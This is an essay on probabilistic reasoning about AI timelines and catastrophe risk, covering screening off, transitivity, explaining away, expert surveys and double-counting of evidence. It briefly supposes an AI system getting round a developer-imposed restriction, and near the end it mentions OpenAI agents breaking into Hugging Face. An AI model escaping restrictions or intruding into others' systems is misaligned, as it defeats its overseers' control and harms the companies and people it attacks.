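Suppose Peter agrees with Helen about S and about how S affects T. His credences in D then average 0.5 if S is true and 0.3 if S is false, the same as hers. E raises his credence in D from 0.38 to 0.43, as it does Helen's, so nobody could tell them apart from how they respond to a new model. But if they both knew that S was true, learning T would raise Peter's credence in D from 0.50 to 0.56 and leave Helen's unchanged.

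This difference matters for policy. Suppose governments agree to restrict large training runs, and the agreement will delay human-level AI past 2035 whether or not scaling works. The agreement gives Helen no evidence about S, so she should leave D at 0.38. Peter should lower it to 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.26, or 0.30. In Helen's network, delaying AI has no effect on alignment, just as holding up the mercury in a barometer has no effect on the weather. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a faulty barometer fails to drop when the pressure falls, a storm is just as likely as it would be with a working one.

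Few people would accept Helen's network as it stands, because D is about solving alignment in time, and a later arrival allows more time. Someone who accepts it must think the extra years would make no difference, perhaps because researchers can't make progress until they can study the systems themselves.

The test can also suggest a direct link where there isn't one. If two events have two separate common causes, they will generally remain correlated even after one of those causes is known. For example, intense competition between AI companies could both bring human-level AI sooner and leave less effort for alignment. Someone who believed this would still raise their probability of D on learning T, even with S settled, because an early arrival would suggest intense competition. They would have to hold the level of competition fixed too before concluding that the date itself affects D.

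A similar problem arises when the common cause is a matter of degree. S could be true because scaling needs ten times today's computing power or because it needs a million times as much. The amount needed affects the arrival date and perhaps how many developers could build such a system. These two may therefore remain correlated when we know only that S is true, though knowing the exact amount would remove the correlation.

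### When support carries along a chain

Support is not transitive, meaning that E can support one claim, and that claim can support another, without E supporting the second. People often shorten the reasoning to "E shortens timelines, short timelines raise risk, so E raises risk." The conclusion may be true, but the two premises don't guarantee it.

Roche and Shogenji repeat an example that Shogenji published in 2003. Learning that someone is an academic philosopher makes it more likely that she has a doctorate, and learning that someone has a doctorate makes it more likely that she is well paid. But learning that someone is an academic philosopher doesn't necessarily make it more likely that she is well paid, because philosophers may earn less than other people with doctorates.

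The chain about AI can fail for the same reason. Suppose a person gives T a probability of 0.4, and gives D 0.5 if T is true and 0.3 if it is false, for an overall probability of 0.38. Then researchers invent a training method that makes AI much cheaper to build and much easier to inspect. The person raises T to 0.6, but lowers D to 0.35 if AI arrives early and 0.25 if it arrives later. Their overall credence in D falls to 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.31. They still think D is more likely if AI arrives early, but the drop in both conditional estimates outweighs the effect of the shorter timeline.

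Shogenji (2003), in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support*, proved that support does carry over if the middle claim screens off the first from the last. In the chain about AI, this means that once someone knows whether AI arrives by 2035, E makes no further difference to D. Atkinson and Peijnenburg give an equation that holds in that case:

P(D | E) − P(D | not E) = [P(T | E) − P(T | not E)] × [P(D | T) − P(D | not T)]

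If E supports T and T supports D, both brackets are positive, so their product is positive and E supports D. Atkinson and Peijnenburg conjecture that Reichenbach already knew this, because the mathematics in his book is nearly the same.

The equation also shows why long chains of this kind give little support. Neither bracket can be more than 1, so each further link usually weakens the support. If E makes a 20-point difference to T, and T makes a 20-point difference to D, then E makes only a 4-point difference to D.

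*Transitivity and partial screening off* (2013) points out that screening off makes support transitive, but it doesn't make counter-evidence transitive, because two negative links multiply to give a positive one. So if a new model is evidence against a slowdown in AI progress, and a slowdown would be evidence against a catastrophe, then, given screening off, the model is evidence for a catastrophe.

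Shogenji thought that screening off usually holds when the evidence is someone's testimony and the middle claim is what they said. If a reliable friend looks at a playing card and tells you it is red, this supports the claim that it is a heart, but once you know the colour, your friend's testimony adds no further support. Shogenji also gave an exception, which Roche discusses in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*. Suppose the Dalai Lama tells you, in Hindi, that he lives in India. Living in India makes it more likely that he speaks Hindi, but hearing him speak it would be excellent evidence that he can, even if you already knew where he lived.

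In this exception the testimony still supports the last claim, and more strongly than the chain alone would suggest. Roche therefore replaced Shogenji's condition with a weaker one, which Patrick Suppes had already found in 1986. The evidence may make a further difference once the middle claim is settled, as long as it never lowers the probability of the last claim:

P(D | E and T) ≥ P(D | T)

P(D | E and not T) ≥ P(D | not T)

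Helen's beliefs satisfy Roche's condition but not Shogenji's. Even if she knew that AI would arrive by 2035, she wouldn't be sure that scaling was the reason, so E would raise her credence in S and with it her credence in D, from 0.44 to about 0.48. If she knew that AI wouldn't arrive by 2035, E would raise her credence in D from 0.34 to about 0.39. Since E raises her credence in D in both cases, the shortened argument gives the right direction.

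If she passed E through her timeline alone, using the new 0.53 for T and her old figures for D of 0.44 if T is true and 0.34 if it is false, she would get 0.53 × 0.44 + 0.47 × 0.34, or 0.39. The correct figure is 0.43, because E affects D through S and not through the date. She shouldn't add the two increases together either, since that would count E twice.

Under the weaker condition, the first claim in a chain can support the last more strongly than the middle one does. Atkinson and Peijnenburg found an example in Queen Victoria's family. Her son Leopold had haemophilia, and so did Rupert, the son of Leopold's daughter Alice. If all you know is that Alice carried one copy of the faulty gene, Rupert had a 50% chance of inheriting the disorder. If all you know is that Leopold had it, Alice must have carried at least one copy, and she might have carried two, in which case Rupert was certain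 to inherit the disorder. Rupert's haemophilia is therefore slightly more likely given that Leopold had it than given that Alice carried one copy.

Something similar would happen to Helen if E, the demonstration that scaling works, were stronger evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 10 instead of 3, E would raise D to 0.47, while learning for certain that AI will arrive by 2035 would raise it only to 0.44.

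To use the chain safely, a person has to check whether E makes alignment look easier, first supposing that AI arrives by 2035 and then supposing that it doesn't. If E doesn't make alignment look easier in either case, the chain works. If it does in at least one case, the chain might still work, since Roche gives an example with billiard balls in which support carries over although his condition fails. But the person has to calculate the result instead of relying on the chain.

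### Two causes of one effect

Sometimes an observation has two possible causes. In a causal diagram, arrows from both causes point to the observation, which is called a collider. If the causes are independent, they become correlated once someone learns about the observation. By contrast, two effects of a common cause are correlated until someone learns about the cause.

Suppose an AI system gets round a restriction its developers placed on it. The system might be far more capable than they thought, or its safety training might be faulty. Before this happens, a person gives each possibility a 30% probability and thinks the two are independent. The person also thinks the system has a 90% chance of getting round the restriction if at least one is true and a 10% chance if neither is.

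The escape raises both probabilities from 30% to 53%. Someone who bases their timeline on how capable current systems are, and their pessimism about alignment on how well safety training works, should now have a shorter timeline and be more pessimistic. If an audit then finds that the safety training was faulty, the probability that the system is unexpectedly capable should fall back to 30%. The audit didn't examine the system's capabilities, but the faulty training accounts for the escape, so the escape is no longer a reason to think the system is more capable. This is known as explaining away. If the audit had found no fault in the training, that probability would have risen to 79%.

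So both beliefs should rise after the escape, but only the belief in a shorter timeline should fall after the audit. Someone who keeps the shorter timeline at that point is relying on an observation that no longer supports it.

Explaining away requires either cause to be enough by itself. Suppose instead that an escape has a 90% chance of happening if the system is unexpectedly capable and its training was faulty, and a 10% chance otherwise. The escape would then raise the probability of each cause to 59%, and the audit would raise the probability of unexpected capability further, to 79%. Two people who agree about the escape and the audit can therefore change their timelines in opposite directions if they disagree about whether a weaker system could have escaped.

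### Objections to the common cause principle

Helen's calculation doesn't depend on whether Reichenbach's principle is true, because she started with S and her own conditional probabilities and calculated the rest from them. The principle matters to someone who reasons in the other direction, from a correlation between two things to a common cause.

Sober (2001) gives the best-known objection to that inference in *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices*. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over the centuries, so bread tends to be more expensive in years when the sea is higher. Yet neither causes the other, and there is no reason to think they have a common cause. Any two quantities that keep rising will be correlated.

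One reply is that such figures don't reveal a probabilistic correlation. To estimate a probability from a series of observations, a statistician usually needs the observations to be independent, like draws from an urn. Sea levels aren't independent, because a high level this year makes a high level next year very likely. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply may also rule out Reichenbach's own example of the theatre company, since an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow.

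Sober thinks the attempts to rescue the principle fail. One of them leads to a weaker principle that avoids the bread-price example, but he rejects that too, for reasons from evolutionary biology. Hoffmann-Kolss (2024), in *Bread prices and sea levels*, instead proposes a restriction on causal models, on which a causal relation should count only if it would remain after adding more variables to the model.

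Whoever is right, Sober's example is a reason to be careful with trends in AI. If computing power and public anxiety about AI both grow for ten years, they will be correlated over those years even if they have nothing to do with each other. Anxiety rising faster in the years when computing power rose faster would be better evidence of a connection.

Another objection concerns overlapping events. Suppose a dart lands at random on a board, and region A lies inside region B. A dart that lands in A has also landed in B, so the two events are correlated, but if the throw is genuinely random, no earlier cause screens them off from each other. The usual reply is that the principle applies only to distinct events. A catastrophe from human-level AI before 2040 and the arrival of such AI before 2040 aren't distinct, because the first entails the second. That entailment explains why credences in them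 are connected, without any need for a common cause. T and D are a better case for the principle, though philosophers have found it hard to define distinctness in a way that excludes the dartboard but not ordinary correlations.

Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory in which a chancy process produces a useful chemical 80% of the time, and releases a pollutant exactly when it produces the chemical. Starting the process is the common cause of both, but it doesn't screen them off, because even when you know the process has started, seeing the pollutant raises the probability of the chemical from 80% to 100%. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. This is a good reply if the principle is a generalization about the actual world, but not if it is meant to be true of causation by definition.

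Quantum physics provides real cases that are harder to dismiss. Measurements on pairs of entangled particles are correlated even when the particles are too far apart for either measurement to influence the other. Physicists and philosophers have proved that no common cause meeting certain conditions could produce these results. But some of the conditions can't be tested, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the results aren't strictly empirical evidence against the principle.

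The principle may also be too easy to satisfy. For any correlation in classical probability theory, mathematicians can construct a larger set of events that contains a common cause with the right probabilities. So no such correlation could refute the principle unless its defenders said more about what a common cause must be like. Similarly, someone who has raised their credence in both T and D can always claim that some deep fact about AI links them. The claim is useful only if they say what the fact is, as Helen did with S, and what would count as evidence against it. If larger models stopped improving, Helen would have to lower both credences.

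## What surveys show after GPT-3 and ChatGPT

We can use probability theory to work out how far a person's timeline and catastrophe probability should move together, but we need surveys to see whether they did among people who know about AI. The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research group that asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. When timelines changed most in that series, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome did not change.

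### Eight years of AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues to take its surveys. According to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), it invited authors from NeurIPS and ICML for the first two rounds. For the later rounds, it invited authors from six venues.

Some respondents name the years by which they expect a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and others give their probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

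| Answered | Venues | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 2061 | 2138 |
| June to August 2022 | 2 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 6 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 6 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts didn't publish the results of the 2024 round until September 2026. The figures here come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round.

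Between the first two survey rounds, in 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, the language model that first persuaded many specialists that scaling would bring large further gains. The forecast date for tasks hardly changed between those rounds, while the date for occupations became 26 years later. If GPT-3 shortened respondents' timelines, something else had lengthened them by the summer of 2022.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between the second and third rounds, a fourteen-month period that AI Impacts called "eventful". This time the forecast date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. Most of the 32 narrower milestones that appeared in both rounds also moved earlier. The timing is consistent with the chatbots having shifted the forecasts, but the survey can't separate their effect from that of anything else that happened in those months.

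The median risk estimate, by contrast, did not change. AI Impacts asks nearly every respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports the same median for 2016.

A separate question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Its median was also 5% in 2023 and rose to 10% in December 2024. The median for an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5% when the forecast date moved by 13 years, but the median for extinction or disempowerment doubled when the date moved by only five. If researchers inferred the danger from the date, we would expect the larger rise in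 risk to come with the larger shift in date.

### What the medians hide

The median's rise from 5% to 10% overstates the change in people's answers. The mean answer to the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. In 2024, 51% of respondents across all versions of the question gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred had said 5% instead of 10%, the median across all versions would have been below 10%.

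Rounding can also hide a change. A researcher who answers in multiples of five would report 5% both before and after trying ChatGPT, even if their estimate rose from 5% to 7%.

The wording matters about as much as the passage of time. In 2023 AI Impacts assigned three versions of the extinction question at random:

| What causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
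| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

A disaster caused by people's inability to control AI is also a disaster caused by AI advances. By the entailment rule, the second row should be no higher than the first, but it is higher on both measures. Because the assignment was random, the groups should have held much the same views on average, so the wording is the most likely explanation. Mentioning loss of control may have reminded people of a way AI could cause disaster that they had overlooked. The gap between two wordings in one month was as large as the change in the median between 2023 and 2024.

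The samples also differ, with response rates of 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the 2024 sample because those companies now publish less at the six venues. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

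*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how surveys of different people can report a tenfold difference in risk without anyone having changed their mind. The audience of an event at Harvard answered a version of the first question, and their median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% band. They had chosen to attend, and the question differed slightly, so the result doesn't measure how opinion changed after 2023.

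AI Impacts has reasonable evidence that its 5% median isn't due to worried people being more likely to respond. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of machines smarter than humans.

That last result may also explain why the median was so steady. Someone who can hardly remember thinking about the subject probably didn't estimate the danger separately for an early and a late arrival and then average the two. They may have chosen 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and an impressive chatbot wouldn't necessarily change that answer.

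Finally, individual answers can change a great deal while the median stays the same. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the quartiles of the 2024 answers as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. A person could go from 15% to 60%, or from 4% to almost nothing, without changing the median. The same is true of forecast dates, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends showing the range of individual responses for that reason.

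### How much the risk estimates should have moved

As worded, the risk questions don't require respondents to give higher answers when their timelines shorten. Neither of the main questions sets a deadline, so how far an answer should move depends on how much more dangerous the respondent thinks an early arrival would be.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has measured that difference. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records).

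*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. Under its definition, a commercial system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the 2050 date is conditional on that agreement, the experts' credence in AGI by 2050 was nearer 40% (half of 80%) than 50%.

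A few weeks later the institute asked how likely it is that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. It also asked how likely this would be under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The scenario figures below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the middle column comes from Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

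| Median expert: AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario specified | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. Peter accepted this direct link between timing and danger, while Helen rejected it. The optimists and pessimists disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

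Suppose someone adopts the panel's figures for 2100 and, for simplicity, thinks that progress must be either slow or rapid. They give rapid progress 40%, and then a new model persuades them to raise this to 67%:

before: 0.40 × 10% + 0.60 × 2% = 5.2%

after: 0.67 × 10% + 0.33 × 2% = 7.4%

A large change of mind about the speed of progress adds about two percentage points to the risk. Rounded to the nearest multiple of five, the estimates before and after that change are both 5%. The flat medians in the AI Impacts surveys therefore don't show that researchers failed to connect timelines with risk, because the medians would look much the same if every respondent had connected them correctly.

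The comparison is limited because the panel's catastrophe is a mass death, which isn't the same as extinction or disempowerment. The two scenarios also differ in more than their dates. Rapid progress would be evidence about what kind of AI people had built, so some of the gap between 2% and 10% may reflect a common cause rather than the shortage of time.

Superforecasters' estimates seem to have changed very little despite four years of remarkable progress in AI. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13% in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022, before ChatGPT, and 2.4% in 2026, though the two groups may not be the same people. The large gap between experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament led to the project described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

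The panel also shows how individuals changed their views, at least on how much AI will matter. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' mean rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. The scale doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so these changes are evidence of how people update, not of how worried they are.

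### A general factor of doom

If people raise their catastrophe probability by much more than two points when their timeline shortens, they may have learned something else about the danger, or something other than evidence may be influencing both answers. Heninger called one such influence a general factor of doom, an idea he got from a survey of climate experts. Those who expected severe damage from warming and had little faith in current efforts to limit it were more opposed to geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) than their more hopeful colleagues. He thought this was backwards, since people who expect the usual measures to fail should be more interested in alternatives. He guessed that the experts answered every question from a general sense of how bad things were.

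To look for the same habit in AI safety, he listed nine questions:

1. How long until someone develops AGI?
2. How quickly will AI improve after that?
3. How fragile are good values, so that a slightly different ethical system would be much worse?
4. How hard is it to teach a value system to an AI?
5. How hard is it to build an AGI that accepts correction?
6. Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones?
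7. How likely is extinction if nobody solves alignment?
8. How hard is it to design good governance for AI research?
9. How hard is it to enforce it?

Some of these answers should be correlated, because one fact about AI can bear on several of them, but people disagree about which ones. Heninger cites Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who seemed to think that AGI arriving soon would make a sudden leap afterwards less likely. Because the arguments point in so many directions, Heninger would be surprised if pessimistic answers went together on all nine questions, and would suspect a general factor if they did.

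He then made a rough check for correlation between three pairs of answers in the 2022 AI Impacts data. The first pair was the date of human-level AI and the chance that technological progress would be ten times faster two years later. The second was the chance of human-level AI within 20 years and the chance that vastly smarter AI would follow within two years. The third was the chance of human-level AI within ten years and the chance that loss of control would cause human extinction, which is almost exactly the pair of beliefs at issue here. None of the pairs looked correlated.

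This counts against a strong general factor among machine-learning researchers, as does another finding. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If the optimists had only been expressing a mood, they might have given such an outcome a lower chance.

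But Heninger's check couldn't have detected a modest, well-justified link. On the forecasting panel's figures, a 27-point difference in someone's credence in rapid progress corresponds to a difference of about two points in their risk estimate. The researchers' risk estimates vary by far more than that, so the link would be invisible to anyone looking at a scatter of their answers. Heninger himself wasn't sure whether the researchers had detailed models of the future or lacked even a simple one.

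Comparisons between groups of respondents show some sign of a link between timelines and risk estimates. AI Impacts found that people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others did and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment. But the two groups may differ in many other ways, and a difference between groups doesn't establish that the individuals with the shortest timelines were the most worried.

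Heninger's suspicion was about AI safety researchers, whom these surveys barely sample. He wanted someone to ask them many questions and examine all the correlations between their answers, and also to check whether people who are pessimistic about AI are pessimistic about other fields. The comparison with other fields would be more revealing, because AI timelines and the strength of the monsoon have no obvious cause in common. The questions would still need care, because someone who believes that governments handle every long-term problem badly has a legitimate reason to be pessimistic about both AI and the climate.

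### What individual forecasters did

A survey that draws a new sample each time can't show whether anyone changed their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* instead collects dated forecasts from people who have made at least two. Most of them moved their timelines earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 the trend reversed. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, came to expect AGI later, as did Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the community on the forecasting site Metaculus. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the collection who changed their forecast moved it earlier. The person who compiled the forecasts had to treat different definitions of AGI as equivalent and guess some of the ranges, so the directions of change are more reliable than the exact dates.

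The collection covers only dates, so we have to rely on people's own accounts of why they changed both their dates and their level of concern. In 2023 Bengio gave partly separate reasons for the two changes, while Hinton, at least in the remarks the press quoted, inferred his new concern directly from his new dates. Hinton's argument therefore depends on the extra premise that an early arrival is more dangerous, and Bengio's depends on it only partly.

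More recent statements can be just as hard to break down into separate beliefs. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as now seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Someone's estimate of near-term risk can rise because they expect powerful AI sooner, because they think it will be harder to control, or both. We can't tell from the quotation alone which of these beliefs changed.

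The reversals of 2025 offer a better test than any of the statements from 2023. Suppose the person in the example above raised their catastrophe probability from 5.2% to 7.4% because they came to expect rapid progress. If they later lower their probability of rapid progress from 67% back to 40%, their catastrophe probability should return to 5.2%. If it stays at 7.4%, they need another reason for the extra 2.2 points, such as new evidence that AI systems are hard to control. If forecasters published a lower catastrophe probability when their timelines lengthened, that would show that their earlier estimates had depended on their timelines.

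## How one observation gets counted twice

A forecaster whose catastrophe probability stays high after their timeline has lengthened again may have counted one observation twice, as Tom did with the chatbot's fluency. In the plainest case of double-counting, a person multiplies their odds by the same likelihood ratio twice instead of once:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × likelihood ratio × prior odds

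Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, illustrate the mistake with a detective who finds an expensive earring and some strands of hair at a murder scene. The detective says the most likely culprit is a rich lady who was visiting the manor. She is the chief suspect because of those clues, so the detective can't then cite them as a further reason to suspect her.

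The effect on Helen's beliefs is easy to calculate. The impressive new model, E, had a likelihood ratio of 3 for S, the claim that scaling works, and affected T and D only through S. If she counts E twice, she multiplies her odds on S by 9:

| Claim | Before E | E counted once | E counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| S: scaling works | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| T: arrival by 2035 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
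| D: alignment not solved in time | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The figures in the last column are consistent with one another, so nobody could find the mistake by checking Helen's current credences without asking how she reached them. There are at least four ways to multiply by the same number twice without noticing.

### One event under two descriptions

Helen might read that a company's new model far outperforms its last one, then that scaling still works, then that the industry has moved closer to human-level AI. All three claims could describe the same model, even though they sound like separate facts.

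For any two pieces of news, E1 and E2, the combined likelihood ratio for S is:

[P(E1 | S) / P(E1 | not S)] × [P(E2 | S and E1) / P(E2 | not S and E1)]

To work out the second fraction, Helen has to suppose she already knows E1. If E2 only describes E1 in other words, E1 makes it certain whether or not S is true. The fraction is then 1, so E2 should not change her belief in S.

The second piece of news is often partly new. Suppose E1 is that the model solves much harder mathematics problems than its predecessor, and E2 is that it writes much better code. Either result alone would have a likelihood ratio of 3. But models that are good at mathematics are usually good at coding too, so after the first result Helen expects the second with 90% probability if S is true and 75% if it is false. The second result's ratio is therefore only 1.2, and the two results together have a ratio of 3.6, not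 9. Her credence in S should rise to 0.71.

The same rule allows someone to learn several things from one event. Ruth noticed that the chatbot was fluent and that anyone could cheaply turn it into an agent. A fluent chatbot might have been hard to turn into an agent, so the second fact was new information even to someone who knew the first.

### A conclusion that returns as evidence

After E, Helen's credence in T is 0.53. A week later she reflects that human-level AI now looks close. She would expect this if scaling worked, so she becomes more confident of S.

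If she had learned that AI will arrive by 2035, she would be right to raise S from 0.67 to 0.875. But she believes T more strongly only because she believes S more strongly, so she can't then use that increase in T as further support for S.

A rule from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey gives the size of the error. Jeffrey wanted to cover experiences that make a claim more probable without making it certain, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight. If an experience changes someone's credence in T directly, and affects S only through T, then:

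new P(S) = P(S | T) × new P(T) + P(S | not T) × new P(not T)

E multiplied Helen's odds on T by about 1.7. If she treats her shorter timeline as news and multiplies by 1.7 again, T goes from 0.53 to 0.66, and S goes from 0.67 to 0.72 by Jeffrey's rule. If she does this four times, T goes above 0.90, although nothing has happened since the company released the model. That is higher than the 0.70 she would give T if she knew for certain that scaling worked.

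Going over an old argument can have the same effect. Someone might raise their catastrophe probability after noticing how badly people reason about AI, then raise it again whenever they see another example. But once they have concluded that most people reason badly about AI, they should already expect to see more examples.

### Repeated glances

Philosophers have argued about a version of this problem since the late 1970s. Hartry Field wanted to separate what an experience contributes from what the person already believed. In 1978 he proposed measuring the contribution by the factor that multiplies the person's odds, which statisticians call a Bayes factor.

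If we instead measure the effect of an experience by the credence the person ends up with, the order of experiences can matter. Frank Döring gives the example of someone trying to work out where in an aeroplane an explosion began. Under this measure, their answer could depend on which row of undamaged seats they noticed first. Field's proposal avoids this because multiplying by two factors gives the same result in either order.

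Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that Field's proposal would let people become certain of something by staring at it. Suppose a glance at a cloth in poor light multiplies the odds that it is blue by 1.5. Someone who is 50% confident that it is blue becomes 60% confident. If the same experience always contributes the same factor, ten identical glances raise that from 50% to 98%, even though the light hasn't improved.

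Carl Wagner answered this in 2002 in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (probability kinematics is another name for Jeffrey's rule). He kept Field's factors but dropped the assumption that an experience has the same factor each time it is repeated. As he put it, "we learn nothing new from repeated glances", so every glance after the first has a factor of 1.

This removes Garber's problem, but it gives up Field's hope that the factor would depend only on the experience. On Wagner's view, working out the factor requires knowing what the person had already learned. Petersen (2008), in *Comments on Carl Wagner’s Jeffrey Conditioning and External Bayesianity*, uses another of Döring's examples to show how odd this can seem. Two people glimpse a shirt under a neon light, and it looks the same bluish green to both. One had been almost sure that it was blue and becomes less sure, while the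 other had doubted it and becomes more sure. In one sense they had the same experience, but on Wagner's view they did not learn the same thing.

Two people can try the same chatbot and coherently change their timelines in opposite directions. Someone who expected a stronger system by now should lengthen their timeline, while someone who expected a weaker one should shorten it.

Petersen also discusses an example from Daniel Osherson in which a look at the sky raises someone's probability of rain from 50% to 70%. If a weather forecast had first lowered it to 30%, multiplying the odds by the same factor would raise it only to 50%. Osherson says that someone who still went to 70% must have seen a more threatening sky. They might instead have ignored the forecast. Similarly, people who say that a new model "puts" their timeline at a certain date, whatever they believed the day before, may be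 ignoring earlier evidence.

If a user gives a chatbot a harder task in a second session and it succeeds when it could easily have failed, that success is new evidence. But feeling amazed again when it repeats a task they already knew it could do is no reason to update their beliefs again.

### Several opinions, one event

Suppose Helen hasn't tried the new model, but three colleagues have. Each started with the same credence in S as Helen, 0.40, judged that the model was evidence for S with a likelihood ratio of 3, and now reports a credence of 0.67. If Helen treats their reports as three independent pieces of evidence, she multiplies her odds by 27 and gets 0.95. But all three reports are based on the same model, so if she trusts her colleagues' judgement of it, her credence should be 0.67.

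Now suppose one colleague has also run her own experiment and reports 0.80. Her odds are 4 to 1, twice the others' 2 to 1, so her experiment must have had a ratio of 2. Helen should count the model once and the experiment once, for a combined ratio of 6, and finish at 0.80 too. Helen can do this only because she knows which evidence her colleagues share.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested whether people make this kind of correction. They asked people, mostly students in Bonn, to guess how many items an imaginary container held, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw A's estimate and three averages from intermediaries, one of A and B, one of A and C, and one of A and D.

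In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, with an average of 7.75. The second group saw 12 and the averages of 12 with each of the other estimates, which were 10.5, 11 and 6. This group had the same information, because anyone who knows that 10.5 is the average of 12 and another number can work out that the other number is 9. Someone who just averages the four messages gets about 9.9, which gives far too much weight to the 12.

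Everyone knew how the messages arose, and nobody could start until they had answered questions about it correctly. Enke and Zimmermann scored each answer for neglect, from 0 for someone who fully corrected for the overlap to 1 for someone who averaged the messages as they stood:

answer = correct average + 3/8 × neglect × (A's estimate − average of the other three)

Enke and Zimmermann report a median score of 0.68 for the 47 people who saw overlapping messages and 0.05 for the 47 who saw the separate estimates. In the example above, a score of 0.68 means an answer of about 9.2. Most people either corrected almost completely or hardly at all, which the median doesn't show. People who neglected the overlap gave answers that were too close to A's estimate. Their answers weren't too high or too low on average, because A's estimate was as likely to be too low as too high.

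To find the cause, the experimenters tripled the payments, which made people take longer but left the median at 0.65. In a simpler version, with only two computers and one intermediary, the neglect disappeared, with medians of 0.00 for overlapping messages and 0.01 for separate ones. That version was very easy, since the intermediary's message was itself the right answer.

Two further versions suggest that people had more trouble noticing the problem than doing the arithmetic. With two computers and three intermediaries, the calculation was no harder than in the simple version, yet the median rose to 0.25. With the original four computers, the median fell to 0.02 when people alternated between overlapping and separate messages. Alternating did not help them with the calculation, but it drew their attention to what the intermediaries were doing.

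People who follow AI get less help than these students did, because nobody gives them a diagram showing which sources relied on which others. Enke and Zimmermann also tested readers with real newspaper reports about economic forecasts. A German research institute had contributed to a joint forecast and also published its own, and readers again seemed to neglect the overlap. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Someone who has read a dozen reports and reactions has still learned of only one break-in, though any details that a later report adds are new evidence.

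Agreement among experts needs the same care. What matters is how far their errors are correlated, since independent experts who are all well informed will also tend to agree. If n equally reliable people make estimates, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average is about as reliable as that of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

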